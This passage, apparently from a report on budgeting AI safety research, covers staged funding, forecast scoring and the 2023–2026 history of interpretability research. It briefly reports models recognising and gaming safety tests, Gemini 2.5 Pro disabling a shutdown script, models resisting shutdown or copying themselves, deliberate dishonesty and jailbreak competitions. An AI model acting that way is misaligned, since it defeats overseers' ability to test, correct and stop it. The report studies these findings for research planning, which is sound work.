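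Trying new options is therefore most valuable early, when the fund still has plenty of money to spend on what works. The fund should experiment less as its two years run out. Rapid progress in AI also weakens the case for experimenting. If the new team's advantage has a 50% chance of disappearing before the next grant, the fund needs twice as much money left, $800,000, to justify the trial. Progress can also make an option better while nobody is trying it. A method for C that failed in 2025 might work in 2027 because AI can write the proofs, so an old failure is a poor reason to reject it permanently.

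Thompson sampling chooses each option with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best, given the evidence. With constant returns and equal credences, the fund would choose A, C and D equally often. After the test of C failed, it would choose A 40% of the time, C 15% and D 45%. Thompson sampling works well for a website that tests headlines on thousands of visitors. A fund that learns the results of its grants once a year will get only one or two chances to adjust, so it may do just as well by reserving a fixed share of the first year's money for untried options.

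Researchers also need to know how the fund will treat failure. The economist Gustavo Manso argues that short-term rewards and strict rules for ending projects suit incremental work, while exploratory work needs tolerance for early failure and a long time to succeed. A fund could therefore be stricter with a team improving an existing evaluation than with one trying to prove a new kind of guarantee. In the example budget, C keeps $3.05 million even after the test fails, which is enough for some work to continue.

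### Staged programmes in practice

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy, manages its grants much more actively than most public funders. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), staff agree on technical milestones with each team, meet the team at least quarterly, and rate its progress green, yellow or red. Red means the project has missed a major "go/no-go" milestone and may not recover. The average grant was $2.3 million.

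ARPA-E usually responded to trouble by changing a project's plan. It added or removed milestones in at least 45% of projects, and the average project's schedule grew by half a year and its budget by $200,000. About 39% of projects were rated red in at least one quarter, but ARPA-E ended only 25 of 440 early, or about 6%.

It is hard to say whether 6% is too few. Some projects recovered after several red quarters in a row, and an automatic rule could have ended them over problems such as a lead researcher's illness. Red ratings improved the next quarter 34% of the time. But staff who can always revise a milestone can also keep a weak project going, and the National Academies had no comparison group to show how often this happened.

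ARPA-E's staff also seem better at limiting losses than at expanding successes. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, found that staff changed projects more in response to poor performance than to strong. If the example fund behaved this way, it would lose much of the benefit of its test, because about 60% of that benefit comes from giving C more money after a success and the rest from cutting C after a failure.

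Goldstein and Kearney also found that projects with reduced budgets or timelines produced less in the short term than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts. The cuts may have disrupted the work, or staff may have correctly picked the weaker projects to cut.

Staged funding makes it easier to back proposals on which experts disagree. At ARPA-E, outside reviewers rate each proposal, but programme directors can overrule them. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) found that directors picked about half of their projects despite low scores, and tended to favour proposals that divided the reviewers, especially if at least one reviewer was very enthusiastic. These projects did as well as the others on short-term measures.

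That is encouraging for problems like C, but short-term measures do not show whether any of the projects transformed energy technology. Kearney also invests with a firm that backs some companies ARPA-E has funded.

Staged funding works only if the money for later stages is still available. ARPA-E's annual appropriation could fall to zero, so the agency sets aside the full cost of each project in the first year. A team can then lose its grant over poor results, but not over a cut in the next budget.

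In the Safeguarded AI programme, Ammann and colleagues are letting the first projects on physical applications run to their planned end, although ARIA has dropped the second stage. They are also considering extensions for a few teams that have made exceptional progress. Letting the projects finish costs more than stopping them all at once, but it is fairer to teams that kept to their agreements. It also lets ARIA learn something from work it has already largely paid for.

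### Evidence from health research

Medicine has the most experience calculating the value of information. Researchers can estimate how many patients a treatment would affect, how much longer or better they would live, and what it would cost. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has used such calculations for years when deciding which treatments the health service should offer. Research funders have used them much less, according to *Value of Information* (Minelli and Baio, 2015).

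A pilot in the United States showed that estimates of a study's value may have little effect on decisions. In *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, Carlson, Kim and colleagues (2018) estimated the value of nine proposed cancer trials for SWOG, a large research network. The estimates ranged from minus $2.1 billion to $16.5 billion. SWOG's executive committee scored each proposal before and after seeing its estimate and changed eight of the nine scores, but no proposal went from approval to rejection or the reverse. The proposal with by far the highest estimate, a trial for cancers of unknown origin, had the committee's worst score beforehand, and its score did not change.

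Information alone cannot have negative value for someone free to ignore it. The negative estimates were mainly due to trials of very expensive drugs, whose cost could outweigh the benefit to patients. Researchers complained that this was unfair because they did not set the prices, so Carlson and colleagues added an estimate without treatment costs. They also added estimates per patient after complaints that trials for rare cancers looked worse. By the end, 42% of the committee members surveyed supported using the estimates in future, 17% opposed it, and the rest were neutral. An earlier British pilot had also changed no decisions, although the committees found the results interesting.

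Flight and colleagues tested how the calculations could have changed three completed British trials. They used each trial's data to simulate a version that stopped when recruiting another patient was no longer worth the cost. A trial of surgery for broken shoulders could have used 42% fewer patients, while a trial of computer-based speech therapy after a stroke should have recruited about 75% more. The redesign raised the expected net benefit of the speech therapy trial by 6.7%, but the gain was under 1% for the shoulder trial and the third trial, which tested an arthritis drug.

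Choosing which trials to run may matter more than adjusting their size. The University of Queensland's *Which clinical trials offer the best return on investment?* describes an Australian pilot that estimated a A$2.3 million septic shock trial would return about A$149 million, or A$64.70 per dollar. The forecast was made before the trial, so it shows how large the stakes can be but not whether the method picks good trials.

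An AI funder has much less reliable numbers than these researchers had. Nobody can count the people a mathematical guarantee would protect in the way a cancer researcher counts patients. The fund should therefore treat $1.0 million as a rough guide, good enough to reject a $3 million test or approve a $100,000 one, but too uncertain to settle whether to fund a $900,000 one.

### How tests go wrong

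Teams that depend on passing a milestone have a reason to propose an easy one. Suppose the team working on C promises to publish two papers within a year, and P, Q and R put the chance of success at 90%, 95% and 90%. Passing would raise C's share of the budget only from 25% to 25.6%, and the test would be worth less than $30,000. The fund can spot easy milestones by asking its advisers for forecasts before accepting them. ARPA-E's staff sometimes make later milestones harder when a team meets the early ones too easily. Easy milestones are still useful for checking that a team is doing the work, but they don't justify a larger grant.

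A demanding test can also fail to separate rival views. The Templeton World Charity Foundation has paid for experiments designed jointly by supporters of competing theories of consciousness. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the first, which compared two of the best-known. One predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when an image disappears, and the other predicted sustained synchronisation at the back.

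Supporters of both theories of consciousness had agreed in advance what would count as passing. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, tests on 256 people did not fully support either theory's central prediction. The research team declined to name a winner, and supporters of one theory published their own interpretation of the data. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* argues that the predictions were peripheral to both theories, so failing them did limited damage. The New York Times (2025) reported that planning for the experiment began in 2018, seven years before publication.

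The experiment was still useful science, since its results challenged both theories. But it would have done little to help a funder choose between them. Before paying for a similar test in AI, the fund should ask each adviser what budget they would recommend after every possible result, including one in which both sides are wrong. If each adviser's recommendation hardly changes with the result, the test is unlikely to help.

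Sometimes a test gives a clear result and the funder ignores it. A programme officer who championed a grant may find reasons to continue it, and people may lose their jobs if it ends. Vague criteria make the result easier to ignore. *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2* gives researchers criteria for deciding when to stop testing ways of recruiting and keeping participants in medical trials. It added the value of further research as a criterion because the five existing ones were unlikely ever to lead researchers to stop.

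The fund can end the grant after the first stage by default, so that someone has to argue for continuing. It could let a programme officer override a failed milestone, as ARPA-E does, but require a written reason and approval from someone who did not choose the team. For C, the $5.85 million would go to A, B and D unless the method passed or the second person approved an exception. The fund should also promise to pay the full amount after a success, because a team that doubts it will get the money will start looking for other work before the year is over.

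## Revising the list and the budget as evidence arrives

The example fund's budget depends on guesses about how research will go and how fast AI will improve, and some of these will prove wrong before the two years are over. If the fund writes them down now and decides when to check them, it can later see which were wrong and change only the parts of the budget that depended on them.

### A procedure for updating

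The fund could follow five steps:

1. For each problem, record why it is on the list, which forecasts support its budget, and where each adviser's evidence came from.
2. Set a review date, and name the events that would bring the review forward.
3. At the review, score every forecast that has come due.
4. Correct the entry on the list first, then recalculate the money.
5. Publish what changed and why, and say which entries the fund reviewed and left alone.

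Medicine has useful rules for the second step. Doctors rely on systematic reviews, which combine the studies on a question. *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) checked 100 reviews for new evidence important enough to justify an update, such as a change of at least 50% in a treatment's estimated effect. Half the reviews needed an update within about 5.5 years, and 7% needed one by the day they were published.

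Some medical researchers now keep "living" reviews, continually searching for new studies and adding them. *Living systematic review* (Elliott, Synnot and colleagues, 2017) recommends this only if the question matters for decisions, the existing evidence leaves real doubt, and new studies are likely to change the answer. Problem C (mathematical guarantees) meets all three conditions. An entry on filters for known abuse images might not, because the science is comparatively mature. A fund could check that entry once a year.

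Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe showed in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969) that a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate gives a false alarm about 19% of the time if researchers repeat it ten times as data come in. The fund might look for new evidence every three months but reopen the budget early only for events that outsiders can confirm, such as the theft of a leading model's weights. Weaker signals can still prompt a closer look. For example, Bengio and colleagues cite an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, which found that discussion of emotional dependence rose sharply almost six months before mainstream journalists reported on it.

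For the third step, the fund could use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose four forecasts come due after a year. The figures for C are the advisers' forecasts for the one-year test, and the others are newly invented.

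| Forecast | P | Q | R | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: test scores predict how much a model helps novices | 70% | 50% | 60% | Yes |
| B: a team finds a goal that another team planted | 50% | 40% | 60% | Yes |
| C: the new training method passes its test | 20% | 70% | 10% | No |
| D: hired attackers fail to copy the weights | 30% | 30% | 20% | No |
| **Average Brier score** | **0.12** | **0.30** | **0.09** | |

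R did best, and Q did worse than someone who said 50% every time. But if the method for C had passed, Q would have had the best score (0.20) and R the worst (0.29). Four forecasts are far too few to rank the advisers. They are more useful for checking whether the reasons behind each entry are still supported by the evidence.

The fund should correct a problem's entry on the list before changing its budget, because the same result can support opposite budgets. When the hired attackers copy the weights, someone who wants to cut D (weight security) can say that the research isn't working, while someone who wants to expand it can say that thieves would get in just as easily. Both may be right. An adviser earlier put D's expected benefit at 15 units (15 percentage points of progress × a 50% chance of use × 200 units). If the adviser now expects only 10 points of progress, but thinks that protection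 is worth 400 units because theft looks easier, the expected benefit rises to 20 units (10 percentage points × 50% × 400 units), and D would deserve more money despite its failure. If the fund changed the budget first, people would be tempted to pick whichever reading supported the budget they already wanted.

The published note can be two sentences long: "Hired attackers copied the weights, so we now expect less progress per dollar on D and more harm if nobody solves it. We have added $500,000."

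### Two editions of the Singapore Consensus

A funder can compare the 2025 and 2026 editions of the Singapore Consensus to see what changed. Both have 13 topics, but the 2026 edition arranges them differently.

| Area | Topics in 2025 | Topics in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 7 | 5 |
| Development | 3 | 3 |
| Control | 3 | 2 |
| Societal resilience | Part of control | 3 |

Resilience was a single topic in Song and colleagues' edition. Bengio and colleagues made it a fourth area because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They also moved the monitoring of AI across society into the new area and made infrastructure for AI agents its own topic.

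Risk assessment has fewer topics mainly because the work is grouped differently. Tests for dangerous capabilities now come under general evaluations, and metrology, the science of making measurements precise and repeatable, no longer has its own heading. A funder who gave every topic equal money would have cut risk assessment from 54% to 38% of the budget, even though Bengio and colleagues consider better evaluations especially urgent.

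The new edition's critical priorities (misuse, downloadable models and AI that resists oversight) rest on different kinds of evidence. For misuse, the evidence is largely incidents and tests of what models can do. Anthropic reported that attackers had used its model for largely automated cyberattacks in 2025, and several companies could no longer rule out a high risk that their models would help someone make a biological weapon. The Internet Watch Foundation found 3,440 AI videos that appeared to show child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The increase of over 26,000% is so large mainly because the 2024 count was tiny, although 3,440 is a serious number in itself.

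This is good evidence that misuse has become more important, but a funder can learn little from it about whether more research would reduce misuse. Bengio and colleagues think existing methods could probably have prevented some recent incidents. For those harms, a funder might do more by getting companies to use those methods than by funding more research.

The evidence on downloadable models is more useful for a budget because it also concerns tractability. These models trail the best closed ones by an estimated three to 12 months. In one experiment, removing text about biological hazards from the training data made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning that knowledge as methods applied after training did. The best methods for making a trained model forget such knowledge withstood only a few hundred steps of hostile retraining. Bengio and colleagues recommend work on both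 approaches. A funder could reasonably favour data filtering and ask applicants who propose forgetting methods why theirs would withstand more retraining.

The strongest evidence on AI that resists oversight concerns testing. Some models recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, which has already made some results unreliable. AI companies also increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety tests, which may make the results harder for people to check. The evidence that people could lose control of AI altogether is less direct. In some experimental settings, models have resisted shutdown or copied themselves, but Bengio and colleagues say current abilities are still too weak for a full loss of control.

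The summary of changes includes new problems and problems that have become more urgent, but no priorities that have fallen. It also leaves out what happened to metrology and whether earlier predictions were correct. These omissions make the list hard to use for a budget, where more money for one problem usually means less for another.

The 2027 edition may have the same difficulty. Bengio and colleagues report a broad expectation that hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview will spread and disrupt cybersecurity within months. They also write that a major biological attack using AI may be possible "within months or years". Neither statement has a probability or a threshold, so their successors will struggle to score it. Those successors could score a forecast such as "a 70% chance that, by July 2027, anyone can download a model that matches Mythos Preview on a named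 hacking test".

### Interpretability from 2023 to 2026

Researchers sharply changed their views of one popular interpretability method in about two years, and many published their reasons. A funder can use these publications to check what it could have known at each stage.

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations, in which many concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite those lists as combinations of a few items from a large dictionary. After promising results in late 2023, many researchers hoped that each item would match a recognisable concept, such as a city or a threat. This might let them read what a model was computing, and perhaps notice if it was planning to deceive someone.

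Soon after those first results, one participant in the exchange *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* thought the work was still far from useful because it explained little of what models could do. But the participant took the results as a good sign and found it hard to be confident that a new field would fail.

Bushnaq (2024) warned in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a model's activations with an autoencoder's version of them usually made the model as poor at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that this seemed true, though it was difficult to convert the drop in performance into computing power. He added that nobody yet knew how to judge an autoencoder's quality.

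Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly measuring how accurately they reproduced activations while using few dictionary items. Nanda and colleagues later concluded that this had been a mistake, because nobody knew how accurate a reproduction had to be before it was useful. In the first six months, they had learned little about whether the method would ever give them what they wanted.

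#### The negative results

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, reported a more direct test. They tried to detect harmful user requests, including those disguised with a jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards. They chose this task partly because they expected autoencoders to have an advantage on it, because a detector that relied on a few meaningful concepts ought to cope better with tricks that weren't in its training data.

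Smith and colleagues compared these detectors with a linear probe, a simple formula that adds up the activations with fixed weights. They trained both on about 4,000 examples and tested them on another 3,850 from different sources and with different jailbreaks. The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A detector using one dictionary item could not learn the training examples. One using about 20 items learned them but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Retraining the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap.

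The autoencoders did help Smith and colleagues find flaws in their data, such as a formatting difference between harmful and harmless requests. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could do about as well on that kind of task too. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* explains that the team's results had become "substantially more negative" than in an earlier post.

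Smith and colleagues didn't think their own experiment alone justified a change of direction. Several negative results on different uses of autoencoders, combined with a shortage of convincing successes, persuaded them to give autoencoder research a lower priority. They did not abandon it, and said that an important and tractable new direction, or major progress on the method's main flaws, could lead them to raise its priority again. A funder could record those conditions as triggers for a review.

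#### The pragmatic turn and its critics

Hopes for interpretability as a whole remained high. In April 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that recent advances had raised the possibility of understanding AI systems before they became overwhelmingly powerful. His view is a reason to think the problem is important, but his company does this research, and his hope is weak evidence about what the next grant will achieve.

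In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues recommended starting with a safety problem, choosing a task that would show progress on it, and trying the simplest methods first. Their main example came from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had appeared to misbehave in 0% of the company's alignment tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern in its activations linked to this recognition, the measured rate rose to about 8%. They had found the pattern using a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better.

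The example shows that interpretability can be useful without a full understanding of the model. It supports starting with a well-defined task less strongly because, as Nanda and colleagues acknowledge, the Anthropic team began by wondering what would happen if it steered the model. They also acknowledge that the team finds objective tasks more useful at the end of a project than during it.

Sometimes interpretability tools aren't necessary. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally disabled a script that would have shut it down. The DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. When the researchers clarified the priority, the model always complied.

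Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, would have liked to see this attitude earlier. In a reply to Braun in May 2026, he said that interpretability had "probably" been "pretty bad" for AI safety overall because the people who worked on it could have done something better. This is one person's judgement, he gave no figures, and Redwood works on alternatives. But a funder should seriously consider what else interpretability researchers could be doing. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people work full-time on pragmatic interpretability alone, which is a large number for a small field.

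Braun had started the discussion by praising people who take on ambitious problems and complaining that jobs and funding discourage them. Shlegeris did not object to ambition in general, and was glad that the research group ARC had pursued its own ambitious work. A project can be worth pursuing with five people but not with 50.

Others defend the original goal. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published soon after the pragmatic programme, argues that really understanding a model makes it much easier to work out what is going on inside it. It cites progress in finding simpler mechanisms that faithfully explain a model's behaviour. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that if researchers must always beat simple methods that don't look inside the model, only work that raised a score will survive. Other critics add that nobody could have predicted how Newton's or Darwin's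 discoveries would prove useful. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* is also hopeful, though the company's business is interpretability.

Nanda and colleagues agree that ambitious work should continue, as "one bet among several". The main disagreement that matters to a funder is therefore how much to spend on it. With the benefit of hindsight, a funder might have moved like this:

| Date | New evidence | Change to the entry | Change to the money |
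|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Autoencoders find recognisable concepts | Add the method, with a useful task it should win by the end of 2024 | Several small grants |
| Mid-2024 | Autoencoders lose much of what a model knows | Record the flaw | Pay for a comparison with simple methods |
| March 2025 | Simple probes win on a task that should have suited autoencoders | Lower autoencoders and raise probes | Let current grants finish, and make few new ones |
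| December 2025 | A simple method repairs a misleading safety test | Split the entry into applied and ambitious work | Most new money to applied work, with a fixed share for ambitious work |
| May 2026 | Shlegeris says the field drew too many people | Add the cost of researchers' time | No change, but ask applicants what they would do otherwise |

The funder's best chance to save time was in mid-2024, when it could have funded the comparison that Smith and colleagues published in March 2025. It had no good reason to drop autoencoders at that point. It also had no reason to cut interpretability as a whole in 2025, since the probes that beat the autoencoders also use a model's internal activations. The IAPS survey, which closed in March 2025, had also found much more agreement about some kinds of interpretability than about others.

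### When AI makes a problem cheaper

AI progress can change an entry on the list even if nobody working on that problem has published anything. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported in October that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. In some cases Claude first fixed bugs it had found. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, once took experts 20 person-years. The comparison is rough because the new proofs cover only particular properties. One shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

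This makes the proofs in problem C easier to produce, but P's and R's main doubts are about real networks and adoption. The first two of the four claims about C were that AI would greatly speed up the theory and that researchers would then prove a guarantee. Even if both became certain, P's estimate of the probability that all four claims are true would rise only from 1.6% to 4%, and R's from 1.1% to 2%. Programmers can define a memory error exactly, but nobody has an equally exact definition of an AI system that does what its makers intend.

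A fall in costs can justify more money, less money or no change. Suppose AI made work on C four times as cheap:

| How progress on C depends on money | Money for C before | Money for C after |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic returns | $5.00m | $5.00m |
| Square-root returns | $4.78m | $11.13m |
| A useful team has a known minimum cost | At least $8.00m | At least $2.00m |

With logarithmic returns, the lower cost has the same effect as doubling the budget twice for free. C makes more progress, but the next dollar adds as much as before, so the ideal budget stays the same. With square-root returns, the next dollar adds twice as much as before, and the fund should move money into C. If the main obstacle was the cost of a team, the fund's original $5 million would now be enough.

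Lower costs also attract other organizations to a problem. ARIA, for example, expected AI companies to do part of Safeguarded AI's work. A foundation may therefore need to spend less on a problem that becomes cheaper to work on, especially if companies can profit from solving it.

When an entry's criterion has been met, the fund should mark the entry as solved and record the date and result. If a harder version is still worth funding, the fund should add it as a new entry with its own reasons. Quietly raising the original criterion instead would hide the success and make the field look as if it never solves anything.

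An entry is obsolete if its answer no longer matters, perhaps because AI companies have stopped building the kind of system it concerns. Often only part of an entry changes. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models make fewer false statements by accident than they used to, but that researchers have caught some models being dishonest to achieve a goal. A single entry on truthfulness would hide this difference, so the fund should split it into one entry on accidental false statements and another on deliberate dishonesty.

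Progress can also make problems harder. More capable models are better at recognising tests, which makes problem A (evaluations) more difficult, and a perfect score may mean only that a test has stopped working. AI helps attackers as well as defenders. According to Bengio and colleagues, new models have raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Verified software could protect model weights, but the fund can't assume that problem D is getting easier overall.

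Before each review, the fund could have a current AI system attempt one unfinished milestone from each grant. If the system completes in a weekend work that the team planned to spend six months on, the team could keep the grant and propose something harder.

### Changing too much, too little or too often

A single striking paper rarely justifies a large change. Suppose a funder in early 2025 gave autoencoders a 50% chance of becoming an important safety tool, and thought a negative result was twice as likely if they would fail to become one than if they would succeed. One negative result would lower the chance to 33%, and four independent ones to 6%.

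But studies are often not independent. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both Smith and colleagues' report and Kantamneni and colleagues' paper, which tested similar detectors. If the four results carried only as much information as two independent ones, the chance would be 20%. Treating related evidence as independent can also make people update too little. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an outsider doubted further bad news about autoencoders because about half the field worked on them, and it seemed unlikely that so many talented people were wrong. But those people had learned from one another, so their number is weak evidence.

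A report can make one study look like several by mentioning it repeatedly. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems. They mention it in their chapter on risk assessment and more than once in their chapter on development. A funder who recorded the source of each piece of evidence would notice that all these mentions refer to the same competition.

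To avoid defending past grants, the fund can ask someone who did not choose those grants whether they would make them today, at the same size. It should also avoid punishing grantees for reporting bad results. Smith and colleagues could publish results against their own method because Google DeepMind employed them to study interpretability in general. A nonprofit that depended on a grant for autoencoders might have had to close after publishing the same results. The fund could promise such a team six months of funding to find a new direction if the team reports that the old one has failed.

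Constant budget changes would make it hard for researchers to hire people or take on students, and small corrections achieve very little. With logarithmic returns, if a review finds that $400,000 should move from A to B, leaving the budget alone would waste only about $33,000. If the review finds that $2 million should move from C to A, leaving it alone would waste about $0.7 million. The fund could therefore ignore changes below $500,000 and give teams six months' notice of larger cuts, except when a project has become dangerous.

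Teams can often change direction faster than their funder can. Nanda and colleagues try to find out within two weeks whether a new idea is working. They also describe a project that explored for a month or two before finding anything clear, and that might have failed if its task had been fixed from the start. The fund can allow for both approaches by letting a team switch methods without permission, as long as it still works on the same problem and explains the change at the next review.
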